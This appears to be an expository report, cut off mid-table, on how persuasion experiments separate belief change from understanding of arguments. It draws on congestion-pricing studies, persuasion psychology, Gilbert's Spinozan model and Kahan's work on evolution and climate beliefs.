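# Telling belief change apart from understanding in studies of argument and persuasion

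## What it means to agree with an argument and what it means to understand it

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people believe. Psychologists have run persuasion experiments since the 1940s, and AI researchers now run them to find out how much a chatbot can change a person's opinions. Most of these experiments ask people how much they agree with a claim, show them a message, and ask again. The difference between the two answers measures *belief change*, a change in how strongly the person believes the claim. Few of the experiments test whether the person understood the message. An argument consists of reasons (premises) given for a conclusion. People can accept the conclusion without understanding the reasons, or understand the reasons and still reject the conclusion.

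The case for charging drivers to enter a city centre at peak hours is a convenient example, because it is short and because New York has tried it:

1. On a full road each extra car slows the cars behind it, and its driver pays nothing for the time the others lose.
2. If entry costs money at peak hours, some people will take the train, travel later or stay at home.
3. On a crowded road, a small drop in the number of cars lets the rest go noticeably faster.
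4. The time saved, together with whatever the city does with the money, outweighs the cost and trouble to the people who pay or change their plans.
5. So the city should charge drivers to enter the centre at peak hours.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about traffic, so traffic data can count for or against them. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to study the New York toll, which since January 2025 has cost most drivers $9 to enter southern Manhattan during the day. Speeds inside the zone rose by 11 percent. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent after that, perhaps because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads had cleared. Premise 4 is a judgment about how to weigh one person's time against another person's money, which traffic data alone can't settle.

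### Four people and one argument

Nadia supports the city's traffic charge and can explain why. When asked what would happen to the argument if nobody changed their plans, she answers that it would fail, because the city would collect the money but traffic would not fall.

Owen can do all of this too, and he opposes the charge. He grants the first three premises and rejects premise 4, because a cleaner with no train home pays the same $9 as a lawyer.

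Petra supports the congestion charge because an economist she trusts supports it. When asked how a fee would speed up traffic, she guesses that the city will spend the money on wider roads. Luis opposes the charge, but he thinks it is a yearly tax on owning a car, so he is objecting to a policy that nobody proposed.

On a scale from 0 to 100, Nadia and Petra might both answer 80, and Owen and Luis might both answer 20. If an article had moved Nadia and Petra up from 50, an experimenter who had only the ratings would record 30 points of persuasion for each.

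Philosophers might dispute the case of Owen, because many of them study understanding *why something is true*, and several of their accounts require the person to believe it. Some psychologists go further and hold that taking in a claim already means accepting it, at least at first. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén argues against the belief requirement with an imaginary physicist, Carrie, who lives in a world where string theory is true. Carrie uses the theory to explain physical phenomena better than almost anyone, but she has doubts about its methods and does not feel that it is true. She *accepts* the theory without believing it, meaning that she treats it as given when she explains things. It would be odd to say that she understands less than an equally skilled colleague who believes the theory.

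Dellsén still requires the theory to be at least roughly true, but even that seems too strong a requirement for understanding an *argument*. Owen grasps how certain reasons are supposed to support a conclusion, and one can grasp that about a thoroughly bad argument, as good logic teachers regularly do.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills would say that Nadia has *cognitive control* and Petra lacks it. A person with cognitive control can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can get from the reasons to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the reasons, and she can do the same in a similar case that nobody has explained to her. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) takes from Hills's work, someone hears that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the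 very needy. A listener without cognitive control can believe the whole sentence on trust, including the "because", with only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion.

Hills wrote about truths, mostly moral ones. This report adapts her list to arguments and adds memory because so many experiments test it. The resulting list has four abilities.

*Recall* is remembering what was said, whether or not one understands how it fits together. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed people in and around New York before and after the toll began, and the share who could identify the correct amount rose from 35 to 53 percent. A person can know the amount without understanding how a toll speeds up traffic.

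Remembering arguments is also less closely tied to agreeing with them than one might expect. *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) describes an experiment in which three groups read the same twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against. One group had to learn the six in favour, another the six against, and the third all twelve. People assigned six arguments remembered an average of 3.0 of them and 0.3 of the other six. Yet the three groups' opinions did not differ, either immediately or a week later. With only 18 or 19 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, if people were persuaded by remembering arguments, a tenfold difference in memory should have produced some difference in opinion.

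*Reconstruction* means restating an argument's reasons, and how they support the conclusion, in one's own words, whether or not one accepts the argument. A person can remember an argument's wording without being able to reconstruct it. For example, Petra might remember the sentence "each extra car slows the cars behind it" word for word from an argument for a toll and still think the toll is meant to pay for roads.

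A reader can also *judge the support*, which means saying how well the reasons back the conclusion, which premise matters most, and what would follow if that premise were false. A careful summariser can fail at this. She may report all four premises faithfully but not notice that premise 2 depends on there being a train.

*Transfer* is using the argument correctly on a new case. The argument above gives no reason to exempt electric cars, because they take up as much road as petrol cars, although an argument about exhaust fumes would. It also gives no reason to charge drivers at three in the morning, when the road is empty. Someone might find every weak point in the case for a road charge without noticing that much the same reasoning applies to aircraft queuing for a runway.

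The order is approximate. Nadia may have forgotten the amount of the toll and every phrase of the article but still be able to rebuild the argument from the single idea that drivers delay one another.

Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Premise 4 gives that objection some support. A carer who has to drive into the centre twice a day may grasp the burden of the charge better than someone who writes a flawless summary of it, and a written test would probably miss this. Other philosophers think that understanding takes no abilities beyond those that ordinary knowledge takes. That dispute matters less for an experimenter, since on either view people who understand should manage tasks that people who have merely heard the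 conclusion cannot. Asking people *whether* they understood is no substitute for such tasks because, as the philosopher Henk de Regt argues, the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### How belief moves without understanding

Petra's route is *deference*, which means accepting a claim because of who or what says it rather than because of the reasons given. Deference need not involve an expert. *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges* describes a survey experiment in seven European countries. Information that such charges work raised acceptance by 9.3 percent compared with people who got no such information. Information about how far people accept the charges once they are in place raised it by 7.1 percent, although it tells readers what other people came to think and nothing about how a charge affects traffic.

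People can also lose trust in a source while its reasons stay the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned that it was meant to persuade them. That disclosure has no bearing on whether the policy under discussion is good. It may have made people trust the chatbot less or examine what they read more closely, but we cannot tell which from ratings of agreement.

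A *framing effect* is a change in judgment that comes from how someone words an issue or which aspect of it they stress. Arlinghaus, Konc and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of framing on policy support*, showed residents of the Berlin and Paris regions videos that described the same city toll but stated different aims for it. Support rose by up to 11.4 percentage points when the stated aim was to reduce air pollution, by 7.1 points when it was to limit climate change, and by 6.5 points when it was to relieve congestion.

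This isn't necessarily irrational, since a viewer who cares more about clean air than travel time has learned that the toll is supposed to serve something she values. But the frame with the largest effect may rest on the weaker evidence. In New York, Cook and colleagues found faster traffic but no detectable change in fine particles in the air. A city report after the first year, which Spangler (2026) covered in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*, found almost no statistically significant change in pollution. The European videos could still be right, because Berlin and Paris have different cars and different air, but the New York results do show that a frame's effect on people's views is a poor guide to the quality of the reason behind it.

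People tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to read or when they have seen it before, even without evidence for it. Fluent prose can therefore win more agreement than its reasons justify. Some people seem less susceptible than others. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which pools three experiments, reports that persuasion was less successful with people who like effortful thinking, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on that trait. The suggested reason is that resisting required people to interpret and answer fluent counterarguments packed with information. This is only a correlation, and within the individual experiments the wider questionnaire that included the trait predicted little.

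People also persuade themselves. In another experiment that Greenwald describes, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant to argue for either general or specialised university education. Each participant made up five arguments for the assigned side, then studied another participant's arguments for the opposite side. Participants' opinions ended up leaning towards the side they had argued for. They could surely reconstruct their own arguments, but they may not have weighed them against the other side's.

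Finally, a person's rating can change even if their belief hasn't. Someone who rates the toll at 50, watches a video praising it and then sees the same question again can guess what answer the experimenter hopes for, and may give it.

### Why deference can be reasonable

None of this makes Petra a fool or a victim. According to Cook and colleagues, 90 percent of the economists surveyed before the New York toll began agreed that it would substantially reduce congestion in the target area, while most were uncertain whether traffic would get worse just outside. Speeds then rose both inside and outside the zone. Someone who had copied the economists' answers would have been right about the centre and reasonably unsure about the area around it.

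Thinking the question through alone might have led to a worse answer. In Yang's surveys, only 20 percent of respondents predicted that they would drive once the toll was in force, but 33 percent did. Some respondents were therefore wrong about their own behaviour, which they might have expected to predict better than any economist could.

Many philosophers are suspicious of taking another person's word on whether a policy is fair. Some explain this by saying that we want understanding in moral matters, which testimony cannot easily provide. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge but denies that this makes it bad to rely on, since ignoring a reliable adviser does not bring anyone closer to understanding. That seems right, though in easy cases testimony may provide understanding too. In an example from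 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who arrives late says "traffic", and the listener understands why they were late.

So someone who is persuaded by an argument without understanding it has not necessarily been manipulated. Manipulation depends on how the message got its effect, such as whether the source lied or hid who was paying. Petra's economist did neither. Even people who understand an argument perfectly can be manipulated by someone who chooses which true premises to show them. We would want to know whether Petra would have believed a bad economist just as readily. This would test her *discernment*, which means accepting well-supported claims more often than badly supported ones.

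### How experiments separate the causes

The basic measurement is a pair of ratings. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives a typical version. Participants rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, have a conversation with a persuader, and rate it again. People who start at 50 or below hear the case for the proposition, and people who start above 50 hear the case against. The score is

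(rating after − rating before) × *s*,

where *s* is 1 if the persuader argued for the proposition and −1 if against. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 after hearing the case for it scores 15. Someone who goes from 70 to 60 after hearing the case against it scores (60 − 70) × (−1) = 10. A positive score means that the person moved the persuader's way.

Ratings can change even when an argument has persuaded no one. People answer a little differently from one moment to the next, and those whose first answer was unusually high or low tend to move back towards the middle. When the direction of the argument depends on that first answer, this drift alone will look like persuasion. To correct for it, experimenters use a *control group*, whose members give both ratings but get no message, or one about something else, and subtract that group's change from everyone else's.

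The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with, and the way to achieve that is *random assignment*. When people are randomly chosen to get the message, the groups will on average match in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody measured.

In Yang's study of the New York toll, support rose from 38 percent before the toll to 41 percent after, but there was no control group, and much else may have changed in those months. Cook and colleagues faced the same problem in studying traffic and used other large American cities for comparison. Yang also ran an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning respondents to see simple graphics about the toll's effect on travel times. Among those who had opposed the toll, learning that it had cut driving times raised support by 9 percentage points. Because of the random assignment, this increase can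 be attributed to the information. The effect was larger for people to whom the information was new, as one would expect if they were responding to evidence, although people can take a graphic on trust just as they can an economist's word.

Researchers use *mediation analysis* to try to find out whether one effect happens through another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video about clean air raises support for a toll by 10 points and belief that the toll cleans the air by 20 points. Suppose also that among people who saw the same video, each extra point of belief is associated with 0.1 points more support. Then 20 × 0.1 = 2 points of the effect come through the belief, and the other 8 come from something else. Arlinghaus and colleagues did this kind of analysis on their European videos and found that most of the extra support came from the framing, while changes in beliefs about the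 toll's effects played a secondary role.

This method can give a wrong estimate of how much of a video's effect runs through belief, because the study randomized which video people saw but not what they came to believe. People who like their city government may be quicker to believe its promises and also quicker to support its tolls. Belief and support will then go together even if neither causes the other, and the estimate will be too high. Measuring belief imprecisely usually lowers the estimate.

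Believing that a policy has certain effects is also different from understanding the argument for it. Petra might come away from the video convinced that the toll cleans the air because the narrator sounded sure of it. To find out how much of a change in support is due to understanding, an experimenter would have to use scores on a test of reconstruction or transfer as the mediator, where Arlinghaus and colleagues used beliefs about the toll.

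## Readers persuaded by a text whose main claim they could not identify

Diakidoy, Christodoulou and colleagues (2015), in *Forming a belief*, measured comprehension and agreement in the same readers to check whether a text was more persuasive to the people who understood it. The readers were 116 university students, either third- or fourth-year undergraduates or first-year graduate students. Before reading, they reported what they believed about the topic, how much they thought they knew about it, and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking (*need for cognition*). Each student then read one of two versions of a 677-word text. Both versions covered two sides of an issue and implicitly favoured one of them, but one version had better arguments than the other.

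Afterwards the students tried to recall the text's main claim and as much of the rest as they could. The researchers also scored the inferences students drew beyond the text, which reading researchers take as a sign of deeper comprehension. Finally, the students rated how much they agreed with the claim and how good they thought the text was.

The text was highly persuasive, and the students thought well of it, whichever version they had read. Yet half of them either failed to identify the main claim or mistook one of the supporting arguments for it. For example, someone reading a case for a road charge might think its main claim is that traffic speeds up when a few cars leave the road. Students who drew more inferences rated the text slightly higher, but no measure of comprehension had a significant effect. More surprisingly, comprehension didn't matter more for one version than for the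 other. If understanding a text helps people judge it, the students who understood most should have preferred the better version by the widest margin.

Readers can agree with a claim they could not identify in the text, because the question about agreement states it for them. A student who found several of the reasons sensible would probably agree with the conclusion when she saw it in the questionnaire. She might have understood much of the text, but she could not have reconstructed the argument, because she did not know which statement the others were meant to support.

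Readers may also notice more than they can report. Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor (2013), in *Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics*, measured how long students took to read each sentence of texts about evolution and television violence. The students slowed down at sentences that clearly supported or clearly opposed the text's position. In earlier research that Wolfe and colleagues cite, students asked to name the opposing theme in short texts could do so for fewer than half of the texts.

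All 116 students in the study read one version or the other, so there was no control group to show how much the ratings would have changed without the reading. A study of this size also has only about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and will often miss a weaker one. Comprehension was probably not the main influence on who agreed, but it could have had a modest effect.

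Among students who knew little about the topic, those who enjoyed effortful thinking rated both the better and the worse version of the text more highly than other students did. But in the experiments with AI assistants described earlier, people with this trait were harder to persuade. Perhaps readers who like thinking but lack the knowledge to check a text put their effort into following it.

### The theory that persuasion begins with learning

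These results are awkward for an old and sensible theory, which treated a persuasive message much like a lecture. The audience had to learn the content before the content could change anyone's mind. The psychologist William McGuire divided the process into two steps, *receiving* a message, which means paying attention to it and comprehending it, and *yielding* to what one has comprehended. The chance of persuasion is then the product of two chances:

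P(persuasion) = P(receiving) × P(yielding, once received).

If the chance of learning the message is zero, so is the product. *A Spinozan Model of Persuasion* (Carpenter, 2010) cites McGuire for the point that a message cannot persuade people who have not learned it.

Under McGuire's formula, readers who differ greatly in comprehension can be almost equally likely to change their minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reader has a 0.9 chance of receiving a message and a 0.3 chance of then yielding to it, for a 0.27 chance of being persuaded. A careless reader with chances of 0.4 and 0.6 has a 0.24 chance. So the lack of a link between comprehension and agreement in the 116-student study doesn't refute McGuire. The students who missed the main claim are a bigger problem for him, but only if receiving a message requires being able to say what it claimed. If a rough impression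 of the reasons is enough, the theory can still hold, but we learn much less from it about understanding.

By 1968 the evidence for the learning theory was weak. Greenwald's foreign-aid experiment found no link between remembering arguments and agreeing with them. He noted that memory for a message and its effect on opinion both fade with time, as they should if one depends on the other. But among people tested after the same delay, those who remembered more were only slightly more persuaded, and not reliably so. Attributing a message to a more credible source could also change opinions without a matching change in what people remembered.

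Greenwald proposed that people respond mainly to their own thoughts about a message. A reader who keeps thinking of reasons in its favour moves towards it, and one who keeps thinking of objections may end up further away than she started. His student Robert Love tested this with 68 people, who read a case either for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the Secretary of State by popular vote. They wrote a one-sentence reaction after each of three paragraphs. Allowing for their initial opinions, Love compared their reactions and their memory with their final opinions, both immediately and a week later. Favourable reactions correlated with final opinion at 0.52 on average, while memory for the message's three main points correlated with it at 0.03.

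The difference is large, but a reaction such as "good point" is already close to a rating of agreement. In related experiments, the thoughts people listed matched their opinions so closely that Greenwald suggested using such lists to measure opinion. If the lists measure opinion that well, they are weak evidence about what caused it.

A reader can also have thoughts about an argument without understanding it. Luis, who mistakes the road charge for a yearly tax on car owners, could write a page of objections to it. Greenwald had good evidence that recall matters little to persuasion, but he did not test reconstruction or transfer.

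### Strong and weak arguments as a test of comprehension

Researchers can also find out whether readers respond to reasons without asking them to explain anything. They write two messages for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments, and randomly assign people to read one of them. Petra, who defers to an economist, should move equally far whichever message the economist sends her. Nadia, who understands the case for the charge, should move further after the strong one. The measure is

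(average belief change after strong arguments) − (average belief change after weak arguments).

A clearly positive result means that at least some readers took in enough of the message to respond to the difference.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo relied heavily on this design in developing their *elaboration likelihood model*. According to the model, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Strong arguments should therefore be much more persuasive than weak ones to the first group, but only slightly more persuasive to the second. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly confirmed the model's central prediction.

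Carpenter used the design to study the effect of hard-to-read text. He gave 360 American undergraduates a message supporting an imaginary candidate for president of Ukraine. In the strong version, the candidate wants an anti-corruption bureau modelled on agencies that have worked in other countries, and an Oxford political scientist endorses the idea. In the weak version, he wants a committee to write a report on corruption, and the argument given is that this is sure to succeed because people have solved many problems by trying to find solutions. Carpenter wrote each version once in plain prose and once in inflated prose, in which the candidate's "good ideas" became "numerous socio-political policies".

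A third of the students received no particular instructions on how to read. They rated the candidate on scales from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 5.52 | 3.56 | 1.96 |
| Difficult prose | 4.74 | 4.37 | 0.37 |

Difficult prose made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, as one would expect if readers have to understand arguments to tell good from bad. Average agreement hides this effect, because the average over strong and weak arguments was about 4.55 for both plain and difficult prose. Carpenter later published an article about 120 readers from a larger study who had no special instructions. They are almost certainly these same students, so the article should not count as a second confirmation.

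The other students had to memorise the text for a quiz or evaluate its arguments for an essay. In both groups the gap between strong and weak arguments was about a point and a half, and difficult prose did not clearly narrow it. Perhaps having a definite task was enough to make people work through the difficult prose. But the statistical evidence that the effect of difficulty differed across the three groups is borderline, and Carpenter had expected difficulty to matter among the evaluators too.

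His results also suggest why memory predicts agreement so poorly. Students who remembered more of the arguments liked the candidate more when the arguments were strong, but less when the arguments were weak and in plain prose. Among all the readers of plain prose, these tendencies cancelled out, leaving a correlation of 0.02 between memory and agreement.

### Why readers may not notice a weak argument

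Carpenter's two candidates differ in more than the quality of their reasoning. In the weak version, the candidate wants to raise taxes on small businesses because he thinks this will make them work harder. A student who dislikes the tax could rate him lower without noticing anything wrong with his reasoning.

The same problem affects Petty and Cacioppo's own materials, which argue that universities should make students pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One strong argument is that graduates would earn higher starting salaries, and one weak argument is that the exam would make students more anxious. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) distinguish an argument's *strength*, how likely the proposal is to have the stated effect, from its *valence*, how desirable that effect is. Earlier experiments had varied both together, and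 readers can prefer a higher salary to more anxiety without following any reasoning.

Petty and Cacioppo pretested their messages and counted one as strong if people asked to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, objected that finding that such messages persuade careful readers is like discovering that bachelors are unmarried. His objection doesn't apply to the model's other prediction, that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak messages will narrow when people think less carefully, because the definition doesn't guarantee that result. But since strength is defined by readers' reactions, the gap may reflect anything readers happen to like.

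The alternative is to choose weak arguments by a logical standard, but readers may not see what is wrong with them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) describes both parts of this problem. Two judges assessed the original exam arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain the stated effect. They gave unfavourable answers to 25 percent of the questions about the weak arguments and 3 percent of those about the strong ones, so the weak arguments really were weaker. But they were also worse in valence, as Areni and Lutz had feared.

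The researchers then wrote new messages for 60 students in Nijmegen. The strong and weak versions promised the same benefits of a final oral exam, and both reported that grades had risen by 34 percent where students took one. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could easily explain the rise. Students liked the exam equally well after either version, even if they had read that their own university would introduce it the following year. With 15 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in attitudes. But only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts that students listed about the message concerned the flaws, which suggests that hardly anyone noticed them.

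When good and bad arguments persuade equally well, we can't conclude that readers failed to understand them. The students in the 116-person study may have followed the weaker arguments and seen no reason to check them, or the flaws may have been too subtle for them to notice. *Multiple‐Text Comprehension and Evaluation* (2024), which Diakidoy co-wrote, notes that adults do not routinely take fallacies into account when they evaluate a text. Prior beliefs also matter. They influenced judgments of everyday arguments more than the arguments' quality did in a study that Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

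Telling people to be critical may not help much. In the 2024 study, undergraduates read four conflicting texts about vegan diets, and those asked to evaluate the texts trusted all of them less than those asked to learn from them. In Carpenter's experiment, students who evaluated the arguments liked the candidate less than students who memorised them, whether the arguments were strong or weak. The evaluators were more suspicious but no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, since the difference in how much they liked the candidate after each kind was no larger than among the memorisers.

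### Does understanding a statement mean believing it first?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave a more basic reason to doubt that experimenters can separate comprehension from acceptance. In his view, understanding a statement involves believing it at first. Rejecting it takes a further step, which people may not complete if something distracts them. Gilbert traced this idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Carpenter retells Gilbert's comparison with a library that saves effort by labelling only its fiction, so that a novel not yet labelled would be mistaken for fact.

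In Gilbert's experiments, people read statements labelled true or false, and some of them had to do another task at the same time. The distracted people often remembered false statements as true but seldom remembered true ones as false. The mistakes also affected later decisions. *Belief*, a philosophical work that summarises this evidence, describes an experiment using a fictional police report with some details labelled as false. Distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false details were incriminating, and shorter ones when they favoured the accused.

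One of the best-known experiments used statements about the Hopi language, which participants had little basis for judging likely or unlikely. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated it with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert would predict. When they were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, explain that this is a problem for Gilbert because, if people accept every new statement before assessing it, its plausibility cannot affect whether they accept it at first.

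A defender of Gilbert could reply that people accept the implausible statements too and then reject them almost at once. A memory test can't easily rule this out, because it comes well after people read the statements. Someone who has forgotten a label has to guess, and will naturally guess "true" for a plausible statement and "false" for an implausible one. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025) therefore analysed memory and guessing separately. The possibility of guessing also weakens Gilbert's original evidence. If distracted people forget more labels and tend to guess "true", they will make the same errors as people who believed everything they read.

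Carpenter designed his experiment partly to test Gilbert's idea on whole arguments. He predicted that students who were memorising would accept weak arguments as readily as strong ones, because they would not evaluate either. The memorisers liked the candidate more than the evaluators did (4.90 to 4.33), but they still clearly preferred him when the arguments were strong. Carpenter concluded that people may give arguments some extra credit when they learn them without evaluating them, but not enough to hide how bad the weak ones are.

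Even if Gilbert is right, a reader can understand a claim and stop believing it a moment later. Owen, who understands the case for the road charge but opposes it, would have believed the premise he rejects only while reading it. An experimenter would need to give people like him time and quiet before asking whether they agree. Otherwise some people who seem persuaded will not have finished rejecting what they read.

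Gilbert's theory also concerns single statements, and people can understand every statement in an argument without seeing how they fit together. The students who missed the main claim of the 677-word text may have accepted it sentence by sentence. Asking them to summarize the text before asking whether they agreed would have given them time to reconsider, but it would also have made them rehearse the arguments, which might have changed their opinions. An experimenter could measure the effect of task order by randomizing which task came first.

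## Students who understand evolution or climate science and do not believe it

Some biology students can explain evolution well and still reject it, much as Owen does with the case for the road charge. According to the theory, living things descend from common ancestors, and much of the change comes from *natural selection*, in which inherited differences that help individuals survive and breed become more common. A student might correctly use natural selection to explain why an antibiotic stops working and still think that God created humans separately.

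Researchers in this field usually write about *accepting* evolution, meaning agreeing that it is a valid account of how life developed, because "believing" sounds like religious faith. They measure acceptance with ratings of agreement, as persuasion researchers do with belief. Dellsén uses "accept" in a different sense, in which one can accept a theory without believing it.

The clearest examples come from interviews. *Exploring patterns of evolution acceptance, evolution understanding, and religiosity* (2024) cites a researcher's interviews with high school students who understood evolution well but did not believe it. It also cites students at an evangelical university who would rather be bad scientists than bad Christians. Such students clearly exist, but a handful of interviews can't show how common they are or whether understanding usually brings acceptance.

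### Photosynthesis and evolution in the same classroom

In *Intentions And Beliefs In Students' Understanding And Acceptance Of Biological Evolution*, Sinatra, Southerland and colleagues (2003) compared evolution with photosynthesis, which hardly anyone disputes. They tested what 93 undergraduates in a biology class for non-majors knew about evolution and about photosynthesis and respiration, and asked how far they accepted the scientific accounts of photosynthesis, animal evolution and human evolution. Students who knew more about photosynthesis were more likely to accept the account of it, but knowledge of evolution was unrelated to acceptance of either animal or human evolution.

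Students' views about the nature of knowledge, such as whether it changes over time, were related to whether they accepted human evolution, but not to whether they accepted animal evolution or photosynthesis.

The study had only 93 students, so it could have missed a modest link between knowing about evolution and accepting it. Finding a link for one topic but not for another also doesn't prove that the topics differ, because one result may be barely statistically significant and the other just short of it.

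Lawson and Worsnop (1992), in *Learning about evolution and rejecting a belief in special creation*, followed students in three sections of a high school biology course through a unit on evolution and natural selection. Before the unit, the researchers measured the students' reasoning skill, religious commitment, knowledge of evolution, and belief in evolution or in *special creation*, the view that God made living things separately. They measured knowledge and belief again afterwards.

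The students who reasoned best gained the most knowledge, but they were no more likely than others to change their beliefs. The class as a whole did not move towards believing in evolution, though individual students may have moved in either direction. The more religious students moved less towards it than the less religious ones did, so some of them may have ended up further from believing it than when they started.

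### What a question about belief in evolution measures

Polls regularly find that about 45 percent of Americans reject the idea that humans evolved from other animals, and commentators often blame science teaching. Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, argues in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that the polls provide no evidence about science teaching. He borrowed his method from exam designers.

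He first gave a general test of scientific ability to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Some of the 18 questions test facts, some test reasoning with numbers, and others have a wrong answer that looks right until one checks it.

He then drew an *item-response curve* for individual questions. This is a graph of how likely people are to answer one question correctly, given how well they do on the whole test. The usual formula is

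P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is a person's ability, *b* is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half, and *a* is how steeply the chance rises. Ability is in standard deviations from the average, and someone one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of people. When Kahan asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, a person of average ability had about a 20 percent chance of choosing nitrogen, and a person one standard deviation higher had about an even chance. A curve with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.4 fits both figures, and it gives 80 percent for someone two standard deviations above average. A question with a steep curve is useful because the answer reveals something about the person's ability.

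The curve for evolution was nearly flat. People judged whether it was true that humans developed from earlier species of animals. Their chance of saying "true" stayed close to 50 percent from one standard deviation below average to one above.

Kahan next split the sample by religiosity, which he measured by churchgoing, prayer and the importance of God in people's lives. On the other questions, religious and less religious people of equal ability did equally well. On the evolution question, a less religious person of average ability had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, while a more religious person of the same ability had about a 30 percent chance. Among the more religious, greater ability did not raise that chance and, if anything, slightly lowered it. The hardest question on the test was about the odds that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Religious people with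 enough ability to have a 70 percent chance on that question had only about a 25 percent chance on the evolution question.

Finally, Kahan added the words "According to the theory of evolution" to the beginning of the statement. The gap between religious and less religious people disappeared, and the chance of a correct answer rose with ability in both groups. His blog, Cultural Cognition, reports that correct answers rose overall from 55 to 81 percent. He argues that the original question forced religious people to choose between showing what they knew and being loyal to who they were.

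The curves show that the original question is a bad test of scientific ability in religious people, but not that people answer "false" mainly to signal that they belong to a religious group. A woman who sincerely believes that God made Adam from dust would give the same answers to both versions as a woman who privately has no opinion and sides with her church.

The new question is also very easy, and Kahan says that a wrong answer indicates only a dismally low level of comprehension. Someone can know that the theory of evolution says humans evolved without knowing how natural selection works, just as Petra knows that economists favour the road charge. The rewording separates belief from recall, which is much less than understanding.

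### A climate test that separates knowledge from political side

Americans divide by politics over climate change much as they divide by religion over evolution. In Kahan's survey, a liberal Democrat of average scientific ability had an 80 percent chance of saying that the earth is warming mainly because of human activity, compared with 20 percent for a conservative Republican of the same ability. For people one standard deviation higher in ability, the figures were 90 and 15 percent.

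If disbelief came from ignorance or careless thinking, the gap should have narrowed among the most able. Kahan thinks able people are better at finding reasons for what their own side believes. He considers this rational for the individual, since one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can make her lose friends. Able people may also follow political news more closely and so know better what their side thinks.

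Kahan wrote a separate test of climate science knowledge and gave it to the same sample. Most of its questions began with "Climate scientists believe" or similar words, for the same reason as in the evolution question. He also had to account for earlier researchers' observation that people who are worried about the environment tend to agree with any alarming statement about it, accurate or not. For example, they correctly say that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but they also incorrectly say that sulphur emissions do.

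Kahan therefore mixed alarming statements that were true with others that were false. Climate scientists do expect warming to flood many coasts, but they don't expect it to cause more skin cancer, or the extra carbon dioxide to reduce photosynthesis. The hardest question was whether they believe that sea levels would rise if the North Pole's ice cap melted. They don't, because the ice is already floating. A person with an average score on the climate test had less than a 10 percent chance of getting this right.

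People who believed in human-caused warming scored no better than people who thought the warming was natural or denied that it was happening. Kahan takes this as evidence that belief and knowledge are separate, but the test's mix of true and false statements partly guarantees the result. On a hypothetical test with four true alarming statements and four false ones, someone who calls all eight true gets four right, and so does someone who calls all eight false. Two people with opposite biases and no knowledge can therefore get the same score.

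The results for general scientific ability are better evidence. People with more scientific ability scored higher on the climate test, and the increase was about the same on the political left and right, though the correlation was only about 0.3. Conservatives with more scientific ability were more likely than other conservatives to know what climate scientists think about human-caused warming, but less likely to believe it is happening.

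Most people on both sides did badly. They tended to say that scientists expected whatever harm the question mentioned, so they got the true alarming statements right and the false ones wrong. Only a minority of the sceptics in Kahan's survey can have resembled Owen. Many sceptics knew roughly what scientists had concluded and thought it was mistaken, but could not have explained the reasons for it.

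### A national survey in which knowledge predicted acceptance

In *No Missing Link*, Weisberg and colleagues (2018) doubted that knowledge mattered as little as these findings suggest. Earlier researchers had mostly studied students, or had used tests too short or too specialised for the general public. Weisberg's team wrote 17 questions on inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation, and gave them to 1,100 people chosen to match the American population. Every question asked what scientists think, so people who rejected evolution could still show what they knew about it.

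At the end of the survey, people chose one of four accounts of how plants and animals came to exist. Those who gave evolution a larger role and God a smaller one tended to know more about it:

| Account chosen | Average knowledge score (out of 26) |
|---|---|
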